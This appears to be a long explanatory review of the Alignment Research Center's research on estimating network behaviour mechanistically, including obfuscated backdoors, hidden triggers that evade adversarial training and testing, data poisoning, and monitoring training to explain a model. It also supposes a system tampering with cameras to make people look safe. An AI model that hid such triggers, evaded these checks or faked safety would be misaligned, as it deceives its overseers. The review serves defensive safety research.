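Neyman limits the length of the advice partly because ARC wants to learn it alongside the weights, which is only practical if the two are of similar size. He also thinks a longer explanation should never be necessary, because a network with much more structure than its own description can hold would itself be an outrageous coincidence.

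Without the third condition, the principle would be almost trivial, because G could ignore the advice and run f on 1/ε² random inputs. The principle's content therefore depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Neyman says ARC's researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work, but nobody outside ARC could prove or refute it without first defining the word.

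### What a mechanistic estimator may conclude from 100 runs

In Neyman's example, the advice contains only a simple argument that the average of f is 0, and G runs f on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. G should return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for n = 20, whereas a sampler would conclude that the average is about 1. The runs establish the output on only those 100 inputs, and nothing in the advice connects them to the rest.

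If f does give 1 on every input, G's answer is badly wrong. Neyman replies that a short explanation of this fact must then exist, and that G would give the right answer if the advice contained that explanation. Sampling can show that the pattern has some reason without finding it, but a mechanistic estimator needs the reason itself.

In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Winer gives a case in which the cautious answer is better. The Liouville function is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. To estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, one might evaluate it at 1,000 of them and find that the values add up to 40. A sampler divides 40 by 1,000 and returns 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that assumes the values are unrelated and average 0 divides 40 by 2³⁰ and returns about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the second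 estimate is much closer.

Winer's estimator can still choose its 1,000 numbers at random. The rule only forbids assuming that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. Winer also applies it to the parts of a network, so if two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator cannot assume that they do so on other inputs.

### Why advice might make up the difference

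Sampling works on every network, so it is not obvious that a method without its central assumption could match it. Neyman considers a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple calculation that treats the gates as independent gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. With 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, the gap is far too large to be chance, so some structure must cause it.

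One possible cause is that different gates share an input. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) outputs 1 on one input in eight, but treating the two halves as independent gives an estimate of one in sixteen because it counts x₂ twice. Advice that identifies the shared input corrects the estimate without any runs.

The circuit might instead depend on only its first 10 input bits and output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. A deviation that small could easily occur by chance in 1,024 coin tosses, so there is nothing to explain beyond the dependence on those 10 bits. The advice records that dependence, and G uses its running time to evaluate the 1,024 cases.

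If G has time for only 512 runs, it can check half the cases and count the rest as 50/50. Its expected squared error is then 1/8192, compared with 1/2048 from 512 random runs. This improvement is modest, which is why the principle requires an estimator only to match sampling. Neyman hopes an estimator that can match sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they contain much more structure.

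### Advice that contains the answer

Neyman acknowledges that the first version has a loophole. The advice could state the average of f, and G could copy it out. That would satisfy the time and error limits for every ε without explaining anything.

His repair gives the network a second input, c, which he calls the context. G must now estimate the average of f(c, x) over x for a random c that nobody knew when choosing the advice. In the final version, G's squared error, averaged over c, must be at most ε² times the variance of f(c, x) over x, also averaged over c. The other conditions stay the same.

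If c has 64 bits, there are about 18 billion billion averages to predict. The advice for a network with a billion weights has room for only a few billion numbers, so it can't list every average. It has to contain something that helps with most contexts, and ARC expects that to be the network's structure.

Neyman requires accuracy only on average over c because requiring it for every c would be hopeless. A network could treat c as a program and run it on x. The advice does not depend on c, so G would have to predict the behaviour of every possible program without advice specific to that program.

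The principle also lets G use advice that comes without proof. Suppose someone tries a vast number of weight settings and keeps the one whose average is furthest from what its structure suggests. The advice can include this fact, but there may be no short proof of it. Neyman estimates that G would take about |θ| times as long without such unproved claims, where |θ| is the length of the weights. For a large model, that could mean billions of times longer.

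### One trigger among 2ⁿ inputs

The obfuscated program from the section on iO outputs 1 on one secret input and 0 on every other. No efficient reader can tell it from a program that always outputs 0. If the principle required an estimator to tell them apart, the obfuscated program would be a counterexample, at least for estimators that get no help.

The true average is 2⁻ⁿ, and the variance is almost the same. The average of N random runs therefore has an expected squared error of about 2⁻ⁿ/N. Guessing zero without any runs has a squared error of 2⁻²ⁿ, which is smaller until N reaches about 2ⁿ.

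With n = 20, a sampler who makes 1,000 runs usually misses the trigger and returns 0, the same as the guess. About once in a thousand such attempts, the sampler hits the trigger and returns 0.001, which is about a thousand times too high. These rare overestimates make the sampler's expected squared error about a thousand times that of the guess.

An estimator can therefore match sampling by running as many different inputs as it has time for and counting the rest as 0. By the time sampling would become more accurate than guessing 0, the estimator has run every input and computed the exact answer. Splitting the input into a context and a remainder does not change this. The hidden trigger is consistent with the principle, but meeting the standard does not expose it. For n = 128, an estimator can output 0 for both programs with an error of only 3 × 10⁻³⁹ on the dangerous one.

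The same holds for the obfuscated pseudorandom functions from the backdoor game, whose outputs average about ½ with or without the backdoor. Guessing ½ is more accurate than estimating the average by sampling until about 2ⁿ runs. For n = 128, the clean function's average differs from ½ by chance, and this difference is typically about 10¹⁹ times as large as the change the backdoor makes to the average.

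Obfuscation causes more difficulty when the average is easy to measure. Suppose one obfuscated program outputs 1 when two pseudorandom bits are both 1 (a quarter of inputs), and another outputs 1 when at least one of them is (three quarters). Sampling fifty runs is enough to tell them apart. A mechanistic estimator can't extrapolate from those runs, so it needs the rule itself, which the obfuscator has hidden. The original program would work as advice and is shorter than the obfuscated one, so the principle still holds here too. But Winer accepts that analysing the weights alone would be hopeless if someone had obfuscated them adversarially. ARC also has a "train and explain" form of the principle, in which an algorithm must find the advice while the network is training.

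### Searching for the inputs that cause disaster

ARC intends to average over inputs chosen to make catastrophes likely, rather than over ordinary inputs. In Neyman's plan, developers first build a catastrophe detector, which labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They then adjust the distribution of inputs, D, to make catastrophes as likely as possible, while training the model to make them as rare as possible. Researchers already train models against inputs designed to make them fail, but ARC's version needs an estimate of how likely catastrophes are under D, even when nobody has seen one.

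In principle, a search could find a single trigger among the 2¹²⁸ inputs in 128 rounds. Each round would split the remaining inputs in half, estimate the chance of catastrophe in each half, and keep the half with the higher estimate. But a sampler with a budget of a billion runs would see no catastrophe in the early rounds, so it would have no basis for choosing a half.

An estimator that only matched sampling could also return 0 for both halves and fail in the same way, so this plan needs estimates far more accurate than sampling gives. Cryptography also limits what any efficient estimator could do with the code alone. If one could always identify the half that contains an obfuscated trigger, its user could find the trigger in 128 rounds and so tell the dangerous program from the harmless one, which iO rules out. For such programs, the search needs advice from someone who knows how the program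 was made.

Unobfuscated networks leave more room for this approach. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well unless it infers that the year is 2032. A tester might write fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model could notice an inconsistency, such as an implausible president. Hilton suggests randomising the details the tester is unsure about. Most of the articles would fail to convince the model, but a few might succeed, and an estimator would only have to recognise that possibility.

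For instance, the model might misbehave only if three internal checks all succeed. Neyman considers the case where the checks are independent and each succeeds on one input in a million. All three then succeed on one input in 10¹⁸, so a sampler would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a single case. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each check's success rate separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the three rates. Seeing each check succeed a hundred times, for a more reliable estimate, would take about 300 million runs.

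As with conditions A, B and C in the first section, the estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the second and third held whenever the first did, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Measuring each condition by sampling also breaks ARC's rule about unseen cases. A fully mechanistic method would also have to derive the three probabilities from the network's structure.

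### Triggers that nobody can produce

Some triggers are easy to recognise but infeasible to find. Neyman's example is a model that behaves catastrophically if its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two primes that nobody is known to have factored. The model can check a pair of factors by multiplying them, but a tester can't supply the right pair. Ordinary adversarial training would therefore never trigger the bad behaviour, so it could not remove it. If somebody factored the number after the model's release, they could set off the catastrophe.

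ARC hopes to handle such cases by describing D without drawing any inputs from it. Hilton gives the similar example of all inputs that a cryptographic hash function turns into a long string of zeros. For RSA-2048, D could be the set of pairs of whole numbers above 1 whose product is RSA-2048. An analysis of the weights might show that the model multiplies two numbers from its input, compares the result with RSA-2048, and misbehaves if they match. The result matches by definition for every input from D, so the chance of catastrophe under D is 1. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimated chance without having a trigger.

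The matching sampling principle does not guarantee this much. It assumes that inputs come from random bits, and Neyman covers more realistic inputs by treating the program that generates them as part of the network. Without the factors of RSA-2048, nobody can write a program that efficiently generates them, so there is no practical sampler to match. The method also needs the comparison with RSA-2048 to be visible in the weights or in the advice. If someone had obfuscated the network, a developer might not know which number, or even which kind of puzzle, D should describe.

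### Results for random half-spaces and random networks

ARC's evidence that mechanistic estimators can match sampling comes mostly from problems with random parameters, which need no advice. The first problem was to estimate the chance that a random vector x has a non-negative dot product with each of k random directions in n-dimensional space. The same calculation gives the chance that a one-layer network outputs only zeros. The chance is 2⁻ᵏ on average over the choice of directions, but it varies with how the particular directions overlap. For two directions, it is 25% if they are at right angles and about 26.6% if their dot product is 0.1.

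ARC's algorithm adds the directions one at a time. After each step, it replaces the function "x satisfies every condition so far" with the closest polynomial of low degree, and at the end it calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. The degree is the largest d for which nᵈ is at most the number of runs a sampler is allowed, so the degree is 3 for n = 100 and a million runs. The obvious way to fit the polynomials takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow, but ARC found a method that takes about 1/ε². The approach also works for some random logic formulas and for permanents of random matrices of +1s and −1s. ARC had no general solution for directions drawn from an arbitrary normal distribution, or for directions that a training algorithm had chosen.

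Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend the evidence to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their algorithm uses the weights of a particular random network without running any inputs through it. It summarises the distribution of values at each layer by cumulants up to some order K, and works out the next layer's cumulants from these. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants measure how pairs of units vary together, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution.

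They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a large width n, this reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε² is at most about 1/n². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers units that compute polynomials, but the main experiments used ordinary ReLU units. On networks 256 units wide, with errors measured against about 17 billion samples, the algorithm's advantage depended heavily on depth:

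- With 2 hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error for the same amount of arithmetic.
- With 4 layers, they were about 10 to 100 times better.
- With 8 layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events, estimating how often the input to a unit in the last layer exceeded 3. They allowed it about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling that many runs does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695, for the same reason as with the hidden trigger. The new method's typical error was under 30% at probabilities 100 times below that threshold, and it beat the alternatives until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below it.

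These rare events differ from a planted trigger because the inputs to a unit in a random network roughly follow a bell curve, and the curve's overall shape carries information about its far end. One trigger among 2¹²⁸ inputs changes each cumulant by a negligible amount, so a low-order summary would miss it.

### Deeper networks and the 2026 contest

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to improve on these algorithms. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its own methods "break down as the depth grows" and that it was very confident they could be significantly improved. Contestants submit a program that reads a random network's weights and estimates the average output of each unit in the final layer. According to AIcrowd, the score depends on the squared error and on how much of a fixed arithmetic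 budget the program uses. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget equivalent to roughly 65,000 ordinary runs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". A contestant writing as jamesrahenry reached a similar view of the published methods in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey compiled with the help of a language model. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32, where the method also became unstable. Small errors in the estimated averages accumulated from layer to layer. The strongest entrants on the public leaderboard had published nothing, so the survey couldn't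 cover their methods.

The organisers then changed the networks to 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order cumulant method that ranked about tenth in this second phase while using a quarter of the budget. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, and the final ranking will depend on networks that contestants have not seen.

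The first phase does not refute the principle, which says that a good enough estimator exists, because contestants had only a few weeks to find one. Still, random networks have no hidden structure, and ARC regards them as the easy starting point. Wu and colleagues do not know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks as depth grows without limit, or on networks of fixed width as the required accuracy increases.

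### Trained networks and obfuscated ones

The evidence is much thinner for trained networks. ARC has studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. Neyman does not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because a bad choice of trained weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates the network's output, before its final activation function, by a polynomial and puts the polynomial's coefficients into the advice. They fit if the hidden layer has more units than the number of runs a sampler could make within its compute limit. The estimator must then add up an infinite series built from those coefficients. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force for extremely wide layers and was looking for a faster method for narrower ones.

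In experiments on language models, methods that search for suitable inputs worked best. Hilton and Gabriel Wu tried to estimate how often small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, would rank a particular word fragment first when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The models had one to four layers, and each method could use about 100,000 runs. The most accurate methods sampled from altered inputs that made the event more likely, then corrected for the alteration. The best method based on the model's internal values was less accurate than these but more accurate than plain sampling, and it used only the last layer. Searching for inputs would not help with a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, which no search can feasibly find.

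Wu and colleagues also trained a small network by lowering a mechanistic estimate of its error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimator may have lost accuracy as the weights became less random.

None of these tests used a network designed to mislead the estimator. Wu and colleagues list trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems, and think both will probably require access to the process that selected the weights. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which advice about structure corrects an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

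One of ARC's ideas for closing this gap is to build an estimator that works for all programs with a fixed time limit, including obfuscated ones. It would also work for every network architecture, because a program can simulate a network. Neyman suggests starting with programs that can't be quickly reproduced by a much shorter program. For any other program, the estimator would receive the shorter version as advice and analyse that instead. For an obfuscated program, the maker's record could serve as the shorter version, if the obfuscator took its random bits from a short seed. The estimator would still have to work out that the obfuscator's output gives the same answers as the original program. ARC has not yet built such an estimator even for random programs. Neyman expects random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step and can imitate any program, to be much harder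 than the random networks in the contest.

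## Can watching the training process get round obfuscation?

Whoever makes an obfuscated network knows what is inside it. ARC's main answer to the hardness results is to give the explaining algorithm the same information. The algorithm would run alongside training, record each piece of structure as it enters the weights, and pass the record to the mechanistic estimator as advice.

### Searching for the explanation and the model together

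The idea is older than the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work on backdoors. In a 2022 post for ARC, Christiano split its plan into three parts: define explanations formally, find them for the behaviours that matter, and check whether a particular output arose the way the explanation describes. He had some idea why the first and last should be possible, but no simple reason to expect that anyone could find the explanations, and he called this the main technical risk.

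With a formal definition and a way to score candidates, however, finding an explanation becomes a search problem, much like training. Suppose that an explanation never needs more bits than the model it explains. Christiano's argument then depends on how the search for the model works:

- An exhaustive search tries every possible model. If a model takes 30 bits to describe, that is about a billion attempts, and trying every explanation of up to 30 bits takes about as many.
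- A local search makes small random changes to the model and keeps those that help. If each change to the model calls for a change of no more bits in the explanation, then updating the explanation takes no longer than finding the improvement.
- Gradient descent is harder to analyse, but Christiano thought it very plausible that an argument for local search would carry over.

He did not think that explanations are always smaller than models, and he gave a counterexample from the Game of Life. The game is played on a grid of cells, and simple rules decide from each cell's neighbours whether it will be alive or dead at the next step. A glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid under these rules. Suppose a model simulates the game from random starting grids, and activity at one place, A, is often correlated with activity at a distant place, B. The explanation is that gliders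 pass over A on their way to B. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation for a correlation might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells, so a search limited to explanations as short as the rules would miss it.

Christiano responds by counting the computation needed to run the model as well as the computation needed to find it. Gliders can cause a large correlation only if the simulation is big enough for them to turn up often. A glider with a border of dead cells fills a square of 25 cells, so any one form of it appears at a given place in a random grid about once in 33 million tries. There are 16 forms, so a starting grid of 100 million cells contains about 50 gliders. An explainer that examines as many random cells as the model simulates would find them too. A specific pattern of 250 cells would almost never appear by chance, so it could matter only if the rules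 tend to produce it, in which case running the game would reveal it.

One conjecture is that finding an explanation takes at most about as much computation as finding and running the model. In 2022 Christiano claimed only that this looked plausible and that ARC had found no clear counterexample. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he calls it the riskier of ARC's two main bets. The other is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. His evidence for the riskier bet is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns and then reliably explained them, all by hand, so gradient descent might also be able to explain what it finds. He still puts the chance that this bet is right below 50%.

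A reader commented that this sounded like a bet that P equals NP, and Christiano replied that the two are not really related. An algorithm that could explain every object, however it was made, would have to solve problems such as factoring. The conjecture is only that an object can be explained with about as much computation as it took to make.

### Telling two mechanisms apart

For some purposes, it might be enough to tell actions apart without explaining them. Christiano imagines a system that chooses actions by predicting their results. Some actions keep people safe, while others tamper with the cameras so that people look safe. "Tractability of explanation" is his term for the claim that one can efficiently find explanations specific enough to separate the two kinds of action. "Tractability of discrimination" is the claim that one can efficiently find a test that separates them, whether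 or not it explains anything.

If discrimination is intractable, even perfect labels for every situation would not be enough to train a system to report whether people were safe. Christiano suggests that the model itself would then, in a sense, not know. In 2022 he had neither a strong argument nor a convincing counterexample for either claim in the worst case, and he worked on discrimination first. ARC's follow-up, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, gives reasons to think that some pairs of mechanisms could be impossible to tell apart efficiently, and considers how to deal with camera tampering in that case.

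One of his test cases came from number theory. If n is prime, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, for every a that is not a multiple of n. The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 also passes this check for every a that shares no factor with it. So a result of 1 can come about in two ways: n may be prime, or it may be one of these rare exceptions. Looking inside the calculation separates the two. With a = 2, repeated squaring gives these remainders on the way to 2⁵⁶⁰:

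| Power of 2 | 35 | 70 | 140 | 280 | 560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

The step from 67 to 1 shows that 561 is not prime, because modulo a prime only 1 and −1 square to 1. Mathematicians know this stronger test well. Christiano wanted to know whether a computer could get from the weaker test to the stronger one automatically.

The obfuscated pseudorandom functions from the backdoor game are a harder case. Discrimination is possible there with the key, but not for any efficient reader who has only the code, so ARC looked to the training process for help.

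### The "train and explain" principle

Neyman's 2025 post for the Alignment Research Center makes this idea precise. The version of the matching sampling principle described in the previous section says that good advice exists, which is little use to a developer who cannot find it. The "train and explain" version adds a training algorithm T, which turns a random seed s into weights, and an explaining algorithm E, which turns the same seed into advice. It claims the following, in this order:

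1. For every architecture, there is an estimator G.
2. For every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant times as long as T.
3. For every ε, G reads the weights T(s), the advice E(s), a random context c and ε. It is mechanistic and takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
4. G's squared error, averaged over c and s, is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output for a fixed context, averaged in the same way.

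The seed s contains every random choice made during training, such as the starting weights and the examples used at each step. Since T and s together fix the whole run, an algorithm that has the seed can replay training and look at any part of it. Neyman imagines E working in parallel with T, adding to the advice as T adds structure to the weights.

If T and E both have unlimited time, T can pick the worst possible weights and E can pick the most helpful advice, which gives the existence version again. Neyman expects that for any limit on T's time or memory, some E with the same limit is good enough. If explaining took as long as training, the developer would need twice as much computation, which he considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

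In a 2026 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer presents monitoring the training process as ARC's way round iO, and says ARC believes any probe that has to withstand an adversary requires such monitoring.

Winer also says that whenever the model learns a fact, the advice should gain the same fact. Suppose the model knows, and no human does, that a certain chemical would improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. The advice would include that fact, so the estimated chance of catastrophe should go up if the model planned to use the chemical. He thinks cryptography makes it infeasible to extract all such facts from a finished model, but that extracting them during training seems likely to be possible. He loosely agrees with people who describe this as training a second model that is known to be honest. Developers would probably use the second model to align the ordinary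 network, then deploy the ordinary one for economic reasons.

### An illustration with an obfuscated network

The following example is an illustration and does not come from ARC. A network takes a 64-bit context c and a 138-bit input x, and returns 0 or 1. The training algorithm does four things with its seed:

1. It takes 128 bits of the seed as the key K of a pseudorandom function.
2. It uses more of the seed to choose 10 of the 138 positions in x.
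3. It writes a program that applies the function with key K to c and the ten chosen bits, and ignores the other 128 bits of x.
4. It obfuscates the program with iO and translates the result into weights.

For a given c, the average output over all x is the average of 1,024 pseudorandom bits, one for each setting of the ten bits. That average typically differs from ½ by about 1.6 percentage points. A sampler with 100,000 runs is typically within 0.16 points of the true average. A mechanistic estimator without advice learns the outputs on 100,000 of the 2¹³⁸ inputs and has no basis for inferring the rest. It returns ½, with a squared error about a hundred times the sampler's.

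An explainer that has the seed can write down the ten positions, which takes about 80 bits. The estimator then runs the network once for each of the 1,024 settings of those ten bits and gets the exact average with about 1% of the sampler's work.

A tester could also find the ten positions by flipping one bit at a time and seeing which flips ever change the output, but this assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones, which could be wrong here. Consider a second program that behaves identically except when a pseudorandom generator, applied to the 128 supposedly ignored bits, gives a certain 256-bit string. By the argument in the section on iO, no efficient reader can tell the obfuscated versions of the two programs apart. An explainer that follows the training run can tell them apart, because it sees whether the training algorithm added the exception. If the algorithm drew the trigger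 from its seed, the explainer can also copy the trigger into the advice.

### Why the advice can go unchecked

Neyman does not require the estimator to verify the advice's claims, partly because the principle already guarantees accuracy. E is an algorithm that somebody has shown to work, on average, for networks that T produces, so its output does not need a separate proof each time.

His other reason, from the previous section, is that some useful advice has no short proof. For example, suppose a training algorithm tries a million candidate networks, each of which behaves like 1,024 unrelated coin tosses, and keeps the one with the highest average, which will be about 57.6%. An estimator that has time for only 100 runs and doesn't know about the search would treat the remaining outputs as 50/50 and be wrong by about 7 points, while a sampler with 100 runs would typically be wrong by 5. The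 explainer watched the search, so it can state that this network was the highest of a million, but the estimator doesn't have time to confirm this and must trust the explainer.

This trust is reasonable only if the developer knows which training algorithm ran. The guarantee is an average over random seeds for one fixed training algorithm T, so it allows large errors on a small fraction of seeds. If an insider ran T a million times and kept the worst result, the actual training algorithm would be the insider's whole search, and an explainer designed for T could give wrong advice without anyone noticing.

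### Short programs as advice

ARC's best guess is that the advice should be some kind of compression, a shorter description from which the weights can be rebuilt. Neyman calls a program efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can construct it in time proportional to its length and then run it. The estimator would rebuild the weights from the advice and compare them with the real ones, so this kind of advice is checkable, though Neyman does not require that.

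The time limit in his definition can rule out the short description that the maker of an obfuscated network has. That description does not count as an efficient compression if running the obfuscator takes much longer than writing out the obfuscated network. The same problem arises with AlphaZero, whose short description yields the weights only through a complete training run.

Winer therefore suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. The first is the short program that repeats the whole training run, and the last would be close to a plain list of the weights. The structure ought to show up in the programs between them.

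He borrows the idea of sophistication to explain what a good description should leave out. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. By this measure random strings are the most complex, although their randomness is the only interesting thing about them. Sophistication counts only the part of the description that captures structure. Roughly, it is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string looks like a typical member. For an obfuscated network, the set might be all the obfuscated versions of one program, with the obfuscator's random bits picking out a member. Neither quantity is computable, because no algorithm can consider every program without a limit on running time, but versions with a time limit are.

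The advice is meant to turn a hard case into a typical one. ARC's existing algorithms need no advice to estimate the average outputs of random networks. If a strange set of weights is a typical draw from some other distribution, the advice can specify that distribution, and the estimator only has to work for typical draws from it.

Neyman is unsure whether an explainer could learn such a compression alongside the weights. Winer says that watching a network's creation may be the only way to get a robust description of its structure, and that the description may itself be a list of programs for creating the network. ARC does not fully understand this connection. If the description is such a list, the record of training would be the explanation, and ARC would still need an estimator that could use it without repeating the training.

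### An explainer with the secret built in

The principle introduces E after T, so E can depend on T in any way, which leaves a gap.

Suppose that, before training, somebody chooses the key and the ten positions from the earlier illustration, obfuscates the program, and copies only the result into the code of the training algorithm T. T then ignores its seed and always outputs the obfuscated program as the network's weights. The "train and explain" principle still holds for this T, because there is an algorithm E that has the ten positions built in and prints them. But only the person who chose the positions could write E, and anyone else who watched the training run would see only the finished weights being copied.

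A developer needs a general method that takes a training algorithm T and produces its explainer E. It isn't enough that a suitable E exists for each T. The method can't rely only on watching training, because for this T it would have to explain an obfuscated program from its code, which is what ARC wanted to avoid. So it also needs an assumption about where the contents of T came from.

The assumption seems safe for gradient descent itself, because the code is fairly short, engineers understand every line, and the developer can generate the random starting weights. But it is not safe for everything that goes into a real training run.

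### Secrets that never pass through the run

The most obvious approach is to use the training data. ARC is willing to learn facts about the world from samples, without explaining those facts mechanistically. Winer's reason is that gradient descent has optimised the model's weights to look good, and possibly to fool people, while nobody has optimised the facts of nature to do either. He adds in a footnote that data poisoning is an exception.

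Kaneko's experiments suggest that an attacker could not install a cryptographic rule by corrupting the labels, but an attacker might instead publish the obfuscated program. A large model could memorise the text, or a model that can run code could download it. The explainer would record every character of the program as it arrived, but not the key, which never left the attacker's computer.

Another AI system could also be the source. Christiano does not claim to cover this case in general. Under *Returning to ARC*, he says that part of the explanation of a handwritten chess program would also have to be written by hand, and conjectures that this would not be much harder than designing the program. That helps if the author cooperates, but an author who obfuscated a program to hide something would not provide the explanation. In his 2026 reply to Matolcsi's critique, Christiano adds that an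 aligned AI might fail to align the systems it builds, and that ARC can only offer it the same techniques it offers human researchers.

The main threat here is an outsider who knows the obfuscated program's secret trigger. A model that has copied the program doesn't know the trigger, so this is a poor example of a model deciding to deceive its developers, unless the program responds to something ordinary, such as a date after the model's release. Current obfuscators are also far too slow for this. If the program is not obfuscated, the explainer can see what it checks for, and ARC's plan for triggers like the factors of RSA-2048 might apply.

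Sometimes nobody knows the secret, as with the colliding inputs of the random compressing layers that Bogdanov and colleagues studied. If training started from such a layer and left it fixed, the seed would give the layer's random numbers but not the colliding pairs, so replaying the run would not reveal them. A full record of training therefore need not contain every input on which a network would behave strangely. This is consistent with the principle, because the pairs are too rare to affect an average.

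Finally, training may be over before the explainer is ready. Matolcsi asks what would happen if ARC offered its finished method to a company that no longer trained models from scratch and only further trained a base model from 2024. He thinks ARC's position was that this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model. A company that had kept the original code, data and random seeds could perhaps repeat the run with an explainer attached, if the hardware reproduced it exactly, but it would have to pay for the training again. For a network downloaded from somebody else, the records needed to repeat the run may not be available.

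### What should the explainer spend its time on?

Matolcsi accepts the idea of building the explanation during training but asks how the explainer would know what to explain. In the plan he describes, a search procedure has a computing budget equal to some percentage of the compute used in training. A score measures the value of each part of the explanation. The procedure explains the most important and easiest things first, and should have covered every behaviour that could hide deception before the budget runs out.

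He doubts that anyone can design such a score. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but knows no theory that connects these facts. A natural score would rate an explanation that derived both from gravity above one that listed them separately, so it would reward the explainer for rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned. There may be endlessly many such puzzles, about the world and about the model's own habits, and the explainer could use up its budget on them without reaching the piece of reasoning that mattered.

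ARC had considered attaching a slow but reliable catastrophe detector to the model and explaining only why the detector rarely raises an alarm. The explainer would work backwards from the detector to the relevant parts of the model. Matolcsi says there was no plan for doing this, and he did not feel the detector had brought ARC much closer to a solution.

Pre-training makes the task larger. Developers use much of their computing power to train a model to predict the next piece of text before they teach it any particular job. The explainer has to start during pre-training and explain the model's low prediction error in a way that can later yield an explanation of any specific behaviour, which Matolcsi calls daunting.

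He worried most about empirical regularities, such as "Obama" following "Barack". Some of these regularities involve tools. For example, a model that answers arithmetic questions with a Python interpreter succeeds partly because the interpreter works, and nothing in the model's weights explains why the interpreter works.

Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan has changed enough to remove the budget problem. ARC now imagines a family of estimators, each with a larger computing budget m than the last. A network with a trillion weights gets one explanation of about a trillion numbers, which describes the structure the network learned and is meant to help with typical questions about the network. The estimator handles all the unstructured detail itself and becomes more accurate as m grows. The explainer therefore does not choose which questions to answer. In Matolcsi's example, it would have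 to capture only what the model learned about apples and the Moon.

Very specific questions are an exception. If somebody picks a question that takes n bits to specify, Christiano says the estimator may need about n further bits of advice. Asking what a network does when given a hidden trigger is a question of this kind. If the trigger is one particular 128-bit input, the question can take 128 bits to specify, so an explanation that works well for typical questions could still fail to cover that input. The extra advice would have to come from somebody who knew the trigger or had seen it being inserted.

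To handle empirical regularities, Christiano proposes learning facts about the data separately, preferring the simplest ones, and deriving the network's behaviour from them. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact that takes a tiny set of weights to store, and "The calculator gives accurate results" would be another learned fact. A learner that prefers simple facts would not adopt "This model always behaves nicely when asked" as a starting point, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano concedes that ARC must still decide which facts about the data to model, and he proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the network's training loss. This should include anything that gradient descent learned about the world by lowering that loss.

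This reply is clearer than the plan that Matolcsi criticised, and easier to refute. But it moves much of the difficulty into the claim that an explainer can capture everything a network learned with about as much computation as training it took. Christiano likewise thinks the changes shift the difficulty to the earlier steps of the agenda and make the later ones more plausible. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with the details.

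### Results so far

The closest thing to a worked example of explaining a network during training is the network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, described in the previous section. The advice there is a list of polynomial coefficients, which ARC set out to compute from the full record of gradient descent, in time proportional to the length of that record. This may be possible because the network's output before the final step is a weighted sum of its hidden units. Each coefficient is therefore a weighted sum too, and every adjustment to the second layer adds a definite amount to each one, so an explainer could keep running totals. Neyman wrote in 2025 that ARC believed it could learn the coefficients in parallel with training.

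This case also avoids the difficulty raised by the argument about obfuscation, because the first layer stays random and training only changes how the units are combined, so nothing in the process could hide a program. As of October 2026, the newest research post on ARC's blog is Winer's, and the other recent ones are about random networks, random products and the estimation contest. None contains a result for "train and explain" beyond the two-layer case, or the fully understood example of structural advice that Winer said ARC lacked.

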